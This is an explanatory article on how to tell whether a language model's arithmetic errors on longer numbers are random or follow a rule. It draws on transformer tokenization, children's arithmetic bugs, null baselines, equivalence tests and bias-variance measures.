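# Whether a model's arithmetic errors on unfamiliar inputs are random or systematic, and how to tell from its outputs

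## What does it mean for an arithmetic error to be random or systematic?

A language model is a program that continues text. Given "349 + 705 =", it writes what its training has made likely to come next, which is 1,054 after enough practice on sums. Such models often add correctly when the numbers are as long as those in their training data, but make mistakes when the numbers are longer. A test score doesn't show whether these mistakes are random or systematic. They are random if nothing about a problem would let anyone predict the wrong answer, and systematic if some rule produces it.

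Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *It Ain't That Bad*, trained small models from scratch on sums of three-digit numbers. One of their models correctly gives 1,054 for 349 + 705. It also gives 1,054 for 1,349 + 2,705, where the right answer is 4,054.

The model seems to have dropped the thousands digit from both numbers, but that is a guess from one example. The guess becomes a rule if it also predicts the answers to sums that nobody had looked at when making it. For example, 3,128 + 4,256 should come out as 384, and 5,349 + 8,705 as 1,054 again. Xu and colleagues found that it does work for every pair of numbers below 10,000. If instead the model gave 1,054 here but answers the rule doesn't predict, such as 9,377 and 2,060, for the next two long sums, the match would be an accident. A given four-digit answer is unlikely to match a rule by luck, but someone who checks a few hundred wrong answers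 against a dozen possible rules will probably find some matches anyway.

### How a transformer writes a sum

Long addition, as taught in school, runs from right to left. To add 147 and 255, one adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2 and carries 1. In the next column, 4 + 5 plus the carried 1 is 10, so one writes 0 and carries 1 again. The last column gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 402. The column sum is the total in a column, including any carry that enters it. A carry leaves the column whenever that sum is 10 or more.

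The transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, writes from left to right in tokens, pieces of text that may be a single digit or a group of digits. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. It therefore has to write the 4 of 402 before it writes the units digit, although the carry starts in the units column. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, trace many addition errors to this mismatch between the order of writing and the order of carrying. Xu and colleagues avoided the mismatch by training their models on answers written in reverse, units first, so it can't explain the result for 1,349 + 2,705.

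Models differ in their tokenization, which is how they split text into tokens. The small models of Xu and colleagues use one token per digit, as do Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two of the three pretrained models that Baeumel and colleagues tested. The third, Llama-3, usually groups three digits into a token. *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into a Llama model, explains that the grouping starts from the left, so 1349 becomes 134 and 9, while 11349 becomes 113 and 49. A digit's token and its place value within that token therefore depend on the length of the whole number.

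A transformer also needs a positional encoding, which marks each token's position, because without one the network has little information about the order of the digits. An absolute encoding gives every slot in the text its own code, while a relative encoding represents the distance between two tokens. Position matters a good deal for longer numbers. Xu and colleagues padded their three-digit numbers with zeros to a fixed width, so the thousands slot always held a 0 in training. The training data therefore didn't determine how the model should treat a 1 or a 2 in that slot.

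Finally, decoding turns the probabilities into a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often the less probable ones come up. Even greedy decoding, which should be repeatable, may give different answers to the same prompt. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that using a different number of processors or batch size changes the rounding inside the network, which can be enough to affect which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

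### What accuracy leaves out

An input is in-distribution if it has the same range and format as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. For the models of Xu and colleagues, an unseen three-digit sum is in-distribution and a four- or five-digit sum is OOD. A model that gets the longer sums right shows length generalization. Researchers can easily tell which inputs are OOD for a model they trained themselves. For a commercial model, nobody outside the company knows exactly which sums the training data contained, so researchers can vary the length of the numbers but can't be sure which lengths are new to the model.

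The three-digit models scored close to 100% on unseen three-digit sums and 0% on longer ones throughout training. A model that wrote random digits would also score about 0% on the longer sums, so the score alone could not show that these models' wrong answers were correct sums of the last three digits.

An intermediate accuracy score also doesn't show whether errors follow a pattern. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) tested models that had learned on shorter numbers by having them add 20-digit ones. Almost all the failures were on sums with at least three carries, including two in a row, and a wrong answer usually had only a few wrong digits, mostly among the first two. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) likewise criticizes relying on a single held-out score. A model may have learned every digit rule it needs and still fail because the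 same small numbers appear in a different layout, and the score doesn't distinguish that failure from a real problem with carrying.

### Repeating an answer and following a rule

A systematic error is a wrong answer that a stated rule predicts from the input, on problems that played no part in finding the rule. A random error is a wrong answer whose occurrence or value no known feature of the input predicts better than a stated chance baseline. Both definitions are about prediction from one problem to another. Neither covers what happens when someone puts the same problem to the model twice, though it is easy to run the two questions together. The answers can combine in four ways:

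| Same wrong answer on every run? | One rule across problems? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1,349 + 2,705 always gives 1,054, and 3,128 + 4,256 always gives 384 |
| Yes | No | 1,349 + 2,705 always gives 3,971, and 3,128 + 4,256 always gives 7,606, with no rule that yields both |
| No | Yes | 147 + 255 gives 402 on some runs and 302 on others, and 348 + 156 gives 504 or 404: the only slip is a lost carry into the hundreds |
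| No | No | 1,349 + 2,705 gives 4,812, then 2,954, then 4,071, and other sums scatter in the same way |

The example at the top is the behaviour of the models that Xu and colleagues trained; the others are illustrations.

People most often overlook the case of a model that gives the same wrong answer, such as 3,971, every time it sees the same problem. Under greedy decoding, and leaving rounding aside, this repetition is expected because a model is a fixed function from prompts to answers. It doesn't show that the errors are systematic, since a fixed function can still be highly irregular across problems. The network's weights are trivially a rule that predicts every answer, so the definition requires a stated rule and a check on fresh problems. A list of the model's past answers would fail that check.

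In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied repeated errors on trivia and science questions rather than sums. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 sampled answers agreed with it in meaning. Such errors were common, at about the same rate in large and small models. They leave the causes open. Their result shows that models repeat mistakes, but it gives no reason to think that one rule produces the mistakes on different questions.

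The literature uses "systematic" in different senses. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) applies it to reasoning mistakes that stem from a model's internal states and not just from chance during generation, which is closer to the question about repetition. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) applies it to errors that share a common cause. Errors with a shared cause often follow a rule that predicts them, but not always. For example, too little practice on long numbers might cause a thousand wrong answers, but knowing that wouldn't be enough to predict any of them.

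### The mixed case

Many recorded errors are partly random and partly systematic. In these mixed errors, chance determines whether the model makes a mistake, and the problem determines where the mistake can occur and what form it will take.

Baeumel and colleagues propose that when a model writes the hundreds digit of a sum, it takes account of the tens digits but not the units. If the two tens digits add up to 8 or less, no carry can reach the hundreds. If they add up to 10 or more, a carry is certain. If they add up to exactly 9, as 4 and 5 do in 147 + 255, the carry depends on the units. On this hypothesis, the model in effect guesses, so it would start the answer with 3 instead of 4 half the time. When Baeumel and colleagues gave Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B sets of problems with different carry patterns, the first digit went wrong mainly in the two sets where the tens digits added up to 9.

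They calculate that such guessing should leave the first digit right 97.4% of the time, and they take the models' scores as a close fit. But the calculation wrongly treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally common. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9, so guesses that are right half the time should give about 95%. With no worked example in the prompt, Mistral scored 94.6% and Gemma 97.1%. If all the errors come from columns that add up to 9, Mistral guesses right roughly half the time and Gemma somewhat more often. These results are still consistent with the hypothesis, but the fit is looser than it first appears.

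Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, express this idea as a formula for much longer numbers. They call a column a close carry if its sum is 9 or 10, one unit from the point where the carry changes. If a model makes no mistakes elsewhere and gets each close carry wrong with probability p, independently of the others, it answers a problem with n close carries correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2%, it gets 94% of problems with three close carries right, and 74% of those with fifteen. The formula gives the probability of a correct answer, and the close carries show where the answer may be off by one, but neither predicts which of those places, if any, will be wrong.

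"Chance" could mean two things here. Whether the model makes an error may vary from run to run, as in the table's example of the lost carry. Or it may be fixed for each problem, so that 147 + 255 gives 302 every time while a very similar sum comes out right every time. Both would fit the same formula. Bie and colleagues looked at how errors spread over positions and problems, not over repeated runs of one problem, and Baeumel and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 0.1, which makes decoding nearly greedy.

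### Why the kind of error matters

If a model's errors follow a rule, one can predict which problems it will get wrong before running them. For a model that drops thousands digits, checking the length of the inputs is enough. The rule also gives a clue to the cause. An error that always ignores the thousands digit suggests that its slot held only zeros in training. Since all the failures share one cause, a single repair may fix them all, which is why *Do It Right!* recommends starting with errors of this type. With a mixed error, screening works only partly. One can count the close carries in a problem and send the risky problems to a calculator, but the model would have solved many of those correctly.

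Repeated runs help with a different set of errors. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) compares two models with the same accuracy on yes-or-no decisions. One is always right on some questions and always wrong on the rest, while the other has the same chance of being right on every question. If both are 80% accurate, a majority vote over three runs leaves the first at 80% and raises the second to 89.6%.

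The gains can be very large when errors are independent. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, sampled answers to each step of a long puzzle until one answer led every other by k votes. They completed more than a million steps without a mistake. If the right answer has probability p and only one wrong answer competes with it, the right answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ), so requiring a three-vote lead raises a model's accuracy on a step from 90% to 99.9%. The right answer doesn't need a majority, but it must be more likely than any single wrong answer. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that an answer with only 20% of the votes still wins if the other 80% are all different. If a model gave 4,054 on one run in five and a different number on every other run, 4,054 would win the vote.

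Voting does nothing for a model that always writes 1,054. And where a wrong answer is merely the favourite, more votes make matters worse. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) grouped the yes-or-no judgements on which a model was right less than half the time. Accuracy there fell from 10.5% with one vote to 2.4% with seven and 0.0% with nine. (The zero is true by construction, since the same nine runs served to pick out the group.)

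So voting can help when the model's wrong answers vary between runs, and screening can help when its errors follow a rule. Both methods fail if the model always writes 3,971 for 1,349 + 2,705 and something equally arbitrary for the next sum. Its runs always agree, and no feature of the problem predicts the error, so the only way to catch it is to do the sum again by other means.

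## How can a suspected rule be tested against a model's wrong answers?

Researchers first developed the basic method to find out whether schoolchildren's wrong answers followed a rule. They tested a suspected rule by using it to predict what a pupil would write on other problems. The same test works on a model, but it needs more statistics because a model can answer thousands of problems and someone can easily try hundreds of rules on them.

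### Bugs and slips in children's arithmetic

In the 1970s John Seely Brown and Richard Burton, at Bolt Beranek and Newman, built BUGGY, a program that imitates pupils who follow a slightly wrong procedure, or "bug", for addition or subtraction. Collins (1978), in *Explicating the Tacit Knowledge in Teaching and Learning*, gives 253 − 118 = 145 as an example. A pupil with this bug subtracts the smaller digit in each column from the larger, whichever is on top. In the units column the pupil calculates 8 − 3 instead of borrowing from the tens, so the answer is ten too large.

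Brown and Burton (1978) ran the program on a subtraction test taken by 1,300 pupils in the fourth to sixth grades. Collins reports that about 40% of the pupils used essentially correct procedures, about 40% made systematic errors, and about 20% made errors that appeared random in the program's analysis. The bug that produces 145 appeared in 54 pupils. The most common bug, found in 107 pupils, was to change a zero to a 9 when borrowing from it, without also borrowing from the next column, which gives 158 for 103 − 45.

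Errors that looked random to the program may still have followed a rule, because the program could only recognize the bugs it had stored. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a boy whose teacher thought for a good part of the school year that his arithmetic was erratic. The researchers thought so too until they found his rule. Whenever a column added up to 10 or more, he wrote down the carry and left out the units digit. For 2,975 + 1,828 he wrote 3,191. From right to left, the columns add up to 13, 9, 17 and 3, so he wrote 1, 9, 1 and 3.

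In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) hold that saying a pupil has a bug means predicting both which problems on a test the pupil will get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers. They accept a bug only if it generates the answers to an entire test. They distinguish bugs from slips, in which people do something they didn't intend to do, and accept that both occur. *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)*, a later summary of the theory, notes that bugs recur regularly in a pupil's work but are not totally consistent, which blurs the distinction somewhat.

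Bugs can be distinguished from slips by testing whether a single faulty rule reproduces a whole set of answers. Only this part of the distinction carries over to language models, because it isn't clear what an unintended action would be for a model.

### Finding a pattern and stating it as a rule

Suppose again that a model gives 1,054 for 1,349 + 2,705 instead of 4,054. Only the thousands digit is wrong, which makes the answer 3,000 too small. The hundreds column adds up to 10, so a carry should have entered the thousands column. Many explanations could fit this one error. With a few hundred wrong answers, one can record which digit is wrong in each, by how much, and where the carries were, then look for a pattern. If the shortfall is always 1,000 times the sum of the two thousands digits, here 1 + 2, the model is probably dropping those digits. If the shortfall is always 1,000 and occurs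 only where a carry should enter the thousands column, the model is probably losing that carry.

Bie and colleagues inspected errors on much longer sums in this way. They compared each answer with the true sum from left to right, stopped at the first wrong digit, and recorded how far off it was and what the column to its right added up to. Stopping there makes sense because the model also writes from left to right, so one mistake can lead to others. They also measured edit distance, the number of single-digit changes needed to turn the answer into the true sum. For most models the distances formed two clusters, one of nearly right answers and one of answers wrong almost throughout, which is a good reason to look for two explanations.

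The next step is to state a rule that gives a complete answer for every problem it covers. "The thousands digit is usually wrong" doesn't do this, since nine different answers to 1,349 + 2,705 would fit it. The truncation rule does. It predicts

(a mod 1000) + (b mod 1000),

where "mod 1000" means the remainder after dividing by 1,000, which for a whole number is its last three digits. For 1,349 + 2,705 that is 349 + 705 = 1,054, and no other answer counts as a match.

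Before counting how many wrong answers match the rule's predictions, a tester has to decide whether "0054" and "54" are the same answer, and which number to take when a response contains several. Bie and colleagues remove commas and then take the string of digits closest to the correct sum, so a response that mentions both the right answer and a wrong one counts as right. This is a lenient way to measure accuracy. In a test of a rule, the choice of number must not depend on the rule's prediction, because taking the number closest to it would create matches.

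### Choosing a null baseline

Some wrong answers will match a suspected rule by chance. The null baseline is the rate of matches we would expect if the model did not follow the rule, and it depends on what we assume the model does instead.

The truncation rule can predict any sum from 0 + 0 to 999 + 999, which makes 1,999 possible answers. A model that picked one of them at random would match the rule on one problem in 1,999, or 0.05% of the time. But the inspection has already shown that this model gets the last three digits right. A fairer comparison is a model that adds the last three digits correctly and then writes a wrong thousands digit at random. For 1,349 + 2,705 it would write 054 preceded by any digit except 4. Nine digits remain, and one of them is the 1 that the rule predicts, so this model matches one time in nine. (The figure holds for any two four-digit numbers whose sum is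 below 10,000, if the model may also write a leading 0.)

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose 12 of 90 wrong answers match the truncation rule. The random-sums baseline would produce 0.05 matches on average, so 12 would look like overwhelming evidence that the model follows the rule at least some of the time. The baseline with a random thousands digit would produce 10 matches on average, and 12 or more about 30% of the time, so the same 12 matches would be no evidence for the rule. If 85 of the 90 answers matched, neither baseline could explain the result, and the choice between them would hardly matter.

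A useful baseline therefore keeps everything the model is already known to get right and randomizes only the part that the rule is meant to explain. A popular shortcut is shuffling, which compares the model's answer to each problem with the rule's prediction for a different problem. This preserves the model's general habits, such as producing certain digits more often, but breaks the link between the problem and the last three digits of the answer, so here it would give a chance rate far below one in nine.

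A model's preference for particular digits can by itself have a large effect on such a test. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) measured how often a wrong digit in a product has the same parity as the correct digit. Guessing would give 44.4%, but one small model wrote so many even units digits that its own baseline for that column was 79.1%.

Bie and colleagues give a chance rate for misalignment errors, in which the model seems to add the numbers after shifting one of them sideways. They count an answer as misaligned if its first six digits match the sum for some shift of up to ten places in either direction. There are 20 such shifts and about a million possible six-digit beginnings, so a random answer would match about 0.002% of the time. This rate is the equivalent of the one-in-1,999 baseline, but it omits a likelier way to match by accident. If one number is shifted by six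 places or more, the sum usually begins with that number's first six digits, so an answer that starts by copying the number and then goes wrong would also match. Bie and colleagues exclude answers that copy an entire number, but not those that copy part of one. In most of their models, though, the most common shift was one or three places, which copying would not produce.

A baseline is even more important for looser patterns. In a close-carry error, a digit is one too high when the column to its right adds up to 9, or one too low when that column adds up to 10. In long sums of random digits, about 19% of columns add up to 9 or 10. If a model's first wrong digit were equally likely to be any of the nine wrong digits, about 2% of its errors would look like close-carry errors. If that digit were always off by one, in a random direction, about 9.5% would. A share of 8% would therefore be about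 four times the first baseline but slightly below the second.

### Counting matches on fresh problems

The agreement rate is the share of the model's answers that equal the rule's predictions. It has to be measured on new problems, because the rule was chosen to fit the ones used to find it. Suppose someone tries 500 unrelated rules on three wrong answers, and each rule has a one-in-nine chance of matching any given answer. Each rule has a 1 in 729 chance of matching all three, so there is about a 50% chance that at least one of the 500 will. On 90 new problems, a rule that fit by chance would match about ten times, while a rule that the model follows would match nearly every time.

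It is best to set some problems aside for testing the rule before looking at any answers. If the rule fails on them and someone changes it to fit, the changed rule has to be tested on new problems. This is easy with a model, which can do another thousand sums on request. According to Collins, the program BUGGY taught teachers to test their guesses this way too. It showed a few answers produced by a hidden bug, and the teacher chose more problems for it to solve. A teacher who thought the bug was clear then had to answer five test problems exactly as the program did. If even one answer differed, the teacher had to keep looking for the bug.

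Brown and VanLehn also worried that, with a flexible enough way of editing the correct procedure, one can build a version that produces almost any set of wrong answers. Finding a version that fits then shows mainly how flexible the notation is. They therefore wanted a theory that limits which bugs are possible. In their theory, a pupil who lacks a step of the procedure gets stuck on some problem and improvises a way around it, using one of a small set of allowed improvisations. The theory should generate the bugs that pupils show but not "star-bugs", procedures so absurd that experts agree no pupil will ever use them. It is harder to say what would be absurd for a transformer, so a test of a suspected rule has to rely more on fresh problems.

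The fresh problems should also include ones that the model gets right. A rule predicts these answers too, which is easy to miss if one collects only mistakes. Brown and colleagues describe a pupil who never clears the carry, so that carries pile up from column to column. The pupil writes 328 + 917 = 1,345 and 989 + 52 = 1,141, each of which is 100 too large, but correctly writes 41 + 9 = 50 and 216 + 13 = 229. These right answers also count as evidence for the bug, because it predicts them. In 41 + 9 the only carry goes straight into the last column, and in 216 + 13 there is no carry.

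The truncation rule also predicts a wrong answer whenever either number has a thousands digit, so a correct answer of 4,054 for 1,349 + 2,705 counts against the rule as much as an arbitrary wrong answer such as 3,971.

It helps to report how often the rule matches the model's output, both over the wrong answers and over all answers. For example, a model that sometimes loses the carry into the hundreds might give 302 for 147 + 255 but correctly give 504 for 348 + 156. A rule that always drops this carry might match 100% of the model's wrong answers but only 50% of all its answers to problems with such a carry. Such a gap is typical of the mixed case.

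### Rival rules

A high agreement rate doesn't show that the model follows this rule rather than another that makes similar predictions. The truncation rule drops digits before adding, while the obvious alternative adds first and then keeps only the last three digits of the true sum, which is (a + b) mod 1000. Xu and colleagues point out this difference when they describe what their models do.

| Problem | True sum | Drop the inputs' thousands digits | Keep the last three digits of the sum |
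|---|---|---|---|
| 1,349 + 2,705 | 4,054 | 1,054 | 54 |
| 1,234 + 2,345 | 3,579 | 579 | 579 |
| 3,128 + 4,256 | 7,384 | 384 | 384 |
| 2,650 + 4,475 | 7,125 | 1,125 | 125 |

The two rules give different answers only when the last three digits of the two numbers add up to 1,000 or more, and their answers then differ by exactly 1,000. If a model gives 579 for 1,234 + 2,345 and 384 for 3,128 + 4,256, both answers fit both rules, so they don't show which rule it follows. If the last three digits are drawn at random, 50.05% of problems can't distinguish the rules.

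A researcher who tests only one rule can mistake a wrong rule for a right one that the model follows with some noise. Suppose the model always drops the inputs' thousands digits, but the researcher tests only the rule of keeping the last three digits of the sum. That rule will agree with the model on about half of a random set of problems, far above a chance rate of one in 1,999 or even one in nine. Its failures are all on problems where the inputs' last three digits add up to 1,000 or more. When a rule fails, it is worth checking whether the failures have something in common before calling them noise.

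A tester can compare the rules by picking problems on which they disagree and sorting the answers into those that match one rule, the other, or neither. The third group is needed because both rules may be wrong. For example, neither truncation explains an answer of 3,054 to 1,349 + 2,705. The model may have dropped the thousands digit of the first number only, since 349 + 2,705 = 3,054, or it may have added the thousands digits correctly (1 + 2 = 3) but lost the carry from the hundreds. Swapping the thousands digits to make 2,349 + 1,705 distinguishes these explanations, because dropping the first number's thousands digit now gives 2,054, while losing the carry still gives 3,054.

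Two different bugs can also produce the same wrong answer in pupils' subtraction. In the standard example of a bug, the pupil takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so 253 − 118 becomes 145. Brown and VanLehn also list a bug in which the pupil adds ten to the top digit but forgets to take one from the next column. That gives 13 − 8 = 5 in the units and 5 − 1 = 4 in the tens, so the answer is again 145. The two bugs agree because the units digits, 3 and 8, are five apart. On 62 − 44, where the right answer is 18, the first bug gives 22 and the second gives 28.

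### Changing a digit that should not matter

The phrase "equivalence testing" has two meanings here, one of which concerns inputs. A rule that ignores part of a problem treats all problems that differ only in that part as the same, and those problems form an equivalence class. For the truncation rule, pairs that share their last three digits are in the same class, such as 349 + 705, 1,349 + 705, 349 + 2,705 and 1,349 + 2,705. If the model follows the rule, changing only the thousands digits should leave its answer unchanged.

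Xu and colleagues ran this check on 349 + 705 and on 128 + 256, changing the thousands digit of the first number, then of the second, then of both. The answers stayed the same, and the probabilities that the model gave to the other digits at each step stayed nearly the same. This is stronger evidence than the answers alone, because the thousands digit could make another answer slightly more likely without changing the one the model writes.

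The check is practical because it doesn't require predicting the model's answer. Someone who suspects that a model ignores the thousands digit can test that without knowing what the model does with the other digits. For the same reason, passing the check is only partial evidence for the truncation rule. A model that wrote 0 for every sum would pass. So would a model that kept only the last three digits of the true sum, because those digits don't depend on the thousands digits of the inputs.

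Two further changes deal with these cases. The first changes a digit that should affect the answer. Under the truncation rule, 1,350 + 2,705 should give 1,055, and a model that always writes 0 fails this test. The second changes the numbers but keeps the last three digits of their sum. For example, 1,349 + 2,705 and 1,030 + 2,024 both have sums ending in 054. A model that keeps only the last three digits of the true sum should answer 54 to both, while one that drops the inputs' thousands digits should answer 1,054 to the first and 54 to the second.

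### How many matches are enough?

Equivalence testing also has a statistical meaning. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data are too unlikely under a null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is "the model follows the rule", the test can provide evidence against the rule but not for it, because failing to reject a hypothesis isn't evidence that it is true.

If a model matches the truncation rule on ten fresh problems out of ten, the result is consistent with the claim that it always follows the rule. But a model that followed the rule on only 80% of problems would also match it on all ten about 11% of the time, so the result can't exclude that possibility. Smaller samples make false confirmation more likely. With three problems, almost any model that matches the rule most of the time has a decent chance of matching it on all three, so collecting less data makes the rule easier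 to confirm. Large samples have the opposite problem, because one miss in 10,000 answers refutes the claim that the model always follows the rule, even though 9,999 matches would be enough evidence for most purposes.

The remedy is to choose in advance a margin within which a deviation would be too small to matter, then try to reject the null hypothesis that the deviation is larger than that. A deviation can usually go in either direction, so this takes two tests, one to rule out a rate that is too low and one to rule out a rate that is too high. Statisticians call this procedure two one-sided tests. If each test uses the 5% level, both reject their null hypotheses when a 90% confidence interval for the rate lies wholly within the margin.

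If a rule is meant to predict every answer, a one-sided test for too low an agreement rate is enough, because the rate can't exceed 100%. Suppose the aim is to show that the model agrees with the truncation rule on more than 95% of problems. If the true rate were 95%, the chance of n matches in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 problems and 4.8% for 59. Claiming more than 95% agreement at 95% confidence therefore requires 59 problems with no misses, or 93 with one miss. Claiming more than 99% agreement at the same confidence level requires 299 problems with no misses.

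Ten matches out of ten support a much weaker claim, that the rate is above 74%. These figures apply only to the kind of problem in the sample. Of 59 randomly chosen four-digit sums, only about 30 would give different answers depending on whether the model drops the inputs' thousands digits or keeps the last three digits of the sum. If the model's answers matched the truncation rule on all 59, those 30 would show that the model matches it on more than 90% of the problems where the two rules differ. To raise that figure to more than 95%, the two rules must give different answers on all 59 problems.

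Both tests apply when the hypothesis predicts an error rate between the extremes. If a model guesses the carry whenever the tens digits add up to 9, as Baeumel and colleagues propose, it should get about half of such problems wrong. Suppose a model errs on 20 out of 40. An ordinary test won't reject a rate of 50%, but the 90% interval runs from 37% to 63%, so the model could still be doing much better or worse than guessing. To show that the rate is within five points of 50%, the interval has to fit between 45% and 55%. That takes about 270 problems if exactly half of the answers are wrong, and more if the split is slightly uneven.

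### One answer, one observation

All of these calculations treat the observations as independent, but the digits of a single answer are not independent. A researcher who tests the truncation rule on 59 four-digit sums therefore has 59 observations, not one for each of the 236 digits. For example, a model that always gets the last three digits right but gets the thousands digit wrong in a way the rule doesn't predict would match the rule on 75% of digits and on none of the answers.

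Each digit also depends on the ones the model has already written. Bolton and colleagues tested patterns in individual wrong digits as if the digits were independent, and they warn that their significance levels are therefore only indicative. Bie and colleagues partly avoid the problem by classifying a close-carry error from the first wrong digit alone. For misaligned sums, they require only six matching digits, because errors tend to compound as the model writes more digits.

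Whole problems can also depend on each other. Putting a thousands digit from 1 to 9 in front of each number in 349 + 705 gives 81 four-digit problems. If a model answered 1,054 to 59 of them, that would be strong evidence that the thousands digits don't affect its answer when the numbers end in 349 and 705, but very little evidence about numbers ending in 128 and 956. To support a claim about four-digit sums in general, the 59 problems should each have a different pair of three-digit endings, with the endings and the thousands digits all chosen at random.

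## What do repeated answers to the same problem show?

Running one sum ten times shows how much of the model's error on that sum recurs on every run, but it gives only one observation about a rule meant to cover many sums. Repeated runs matter most for mixed errors, where the random part may change with each run or be fixed for each problem.

### Splitting an error into bias and variance

Statisticians call the part of an error that persists bias, and the part that changes from run to run variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this split to study whether AI systems fail consistently or erratically. The total error is the squared bias plus the variance, and they define incoherence as the variance's share of it:

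incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

For a set of problems, they add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors.

Applying this to a sum requires a measure of how far apart two answers are. One version in the paper, the Brier score, treats every possible answer as a separate category. Suppose a model answers 1,349 + 2,705 ten times. Each run counts as 1 for the answer it gives and 0 for all others, so an answer's average over the runs is the share of runs that gave it. The squared bias is the sum of the squared differences between these shares and the ideal, which is 1 for 4,054 and 0 for everything else. The variance is the sum of the squared differences between a single run's 1s and 0s and the shares, averaged over the runs.

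If the ten runs give ten different wrong answers, each answer has a share of 0.1. The squared bias is 1² + 10 × 0.1² = 1.1, where the first term comes from the correct answer, 4,054, which no run gave. Each run differs from the shares by 0.9 on its own answer and by 0.1 on each of the other nine, so the variance is 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9. The incoherence is 0.9 / (1.1 + 0.9) = 0.45.

| Ten answers to 1,349 + 2,705 | Squared bias | Variance | Incoherence | Collision index |
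|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,054 ten times | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten different wrong answers | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 4,054 five times, 3,054 five times | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1,054 five times, 54 five times | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

In both split cases, the two answers differ by one carry into the thousands. In the first, one answer is right. In the second, the model also drops the thousands digits of the inputs, so both answers are wrong.

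Ten different wrong answers have a lower incoherence than an even split between the right answer and one wrong answer. When no run is right, this version of the measure can't exceed 0.5, however scattered the answers are. When all of a model's wrong runs on a problem give the same answer, its incoherence equals its accuracy on that problem. If it writes the correct answer, 4,054, on nine runs and loses the carry on the tenth, its incoherence is 0.9, although it makes only one kind of mistake.

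The last column shows the collision index from *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), which is the chance that two wrong answers picked at random from the runs are the same. The index leaves out right answers so, unlike incoherence, it distinguishes the scattered answers from the single lost carry.

Treating the answers as numbers instead of categories would also change the result. If the correct answer is 4,054 and a model writes 3,054 on half its runs and 5,054 on the other half, its average is correct, so it would have no bias and an incoherence of 1. Treated as categories, the same answers give an incoherence of 0.25. Categories are usually better for testing rules, because a rule predicts an exact answer.

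### What Hägele and colleagues found

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question from several models, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The questions covered science, general knowledge, coding and AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned longer. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

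None of these tasks is an arithmetic problem. The closest is an experiment in which small transformers wrote, digit by digit, the steps of a program searching for the lowest point of a curved surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. But the models used greedy decoding, so each starting point gave only one path, and the variance must come from differences between starting points. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about repeated answers to the same problem.

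The link between long reasoning and incoherence may also have another cause. The blog post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that some questions have more answers that a long argument can make plausible. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects to the word "incoherence", since a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. A reply on behalf of the paper's authors accepts that the word causes confusion and suggests "cross-sample error-consistency", which describes well what the measure would show for sums.

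Switching on the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models made their wrong answers coincide more often in all ten of Althoubi's comparisons, which covered five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions. On one set of 500 mathematics problems, the smaller model's collision index rose from 0.38 to 0.51. This result and that of Hägele and colleagues can both be true despite the apparent conflict, because Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, whereas Hägele and colleagues compared longer with shorter reasoning. Incoherence can also rise without any change in the collision index. If a model goes from writing the correct answer, 4,054, on half its runs to writing it on nine runs in ten, and every wrong answer is 3,054, its incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while its collision index stays at 1.

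### Why repetition needs other problems

If a model gives the same answer every time it sees a problem, it could be following the truncation rule or giving an arbitrary fixed answer such as 3,971. We can distinguish the two only by testing it on other sums.

Bolton and colleagues ran 16,991 multiplications once each with greedy decoding, where repeated runs would mostly have returned the same answers. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time, more than twice the chance rate. They found this pattern by comparing different problems, and repeating the same problem would not have revealed it.

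High variance is just as ambiguous. The answers may be widely scattered, or the model may randomly keep or drop a single carry. The answers to one problem can show which happened there, but not whether the model is inconsistent on the same kind of carry in other problems. A figure pooled across problems hides even more. An incoherence of 0.25 could mean that the model splits its answers to every sum between two wrong ones, such as 1,054 and 54. It could also mean that the model always truncates a third of the sums and, on the rest, is right half the time and loses one carry the other half. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* makes a similar complaint about the figures of Hägele and colleagues.

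Repeating problems is most useful when there are many of them. Suppose a model gets half of 200 sums wrong, each time by losing one doubtful carry. If each run's outcome is random, ten runs of each sum will nearly always produce both answers, because ten fair coin flips all come out the same only once in 512 tries. If the outcome is fixed for each problem, about 100 sums will lose the carry every time and the rest never will. Accuracy is 50% in both cases. In the second case, the next step is to look for something that the 100 failed sums have in common.

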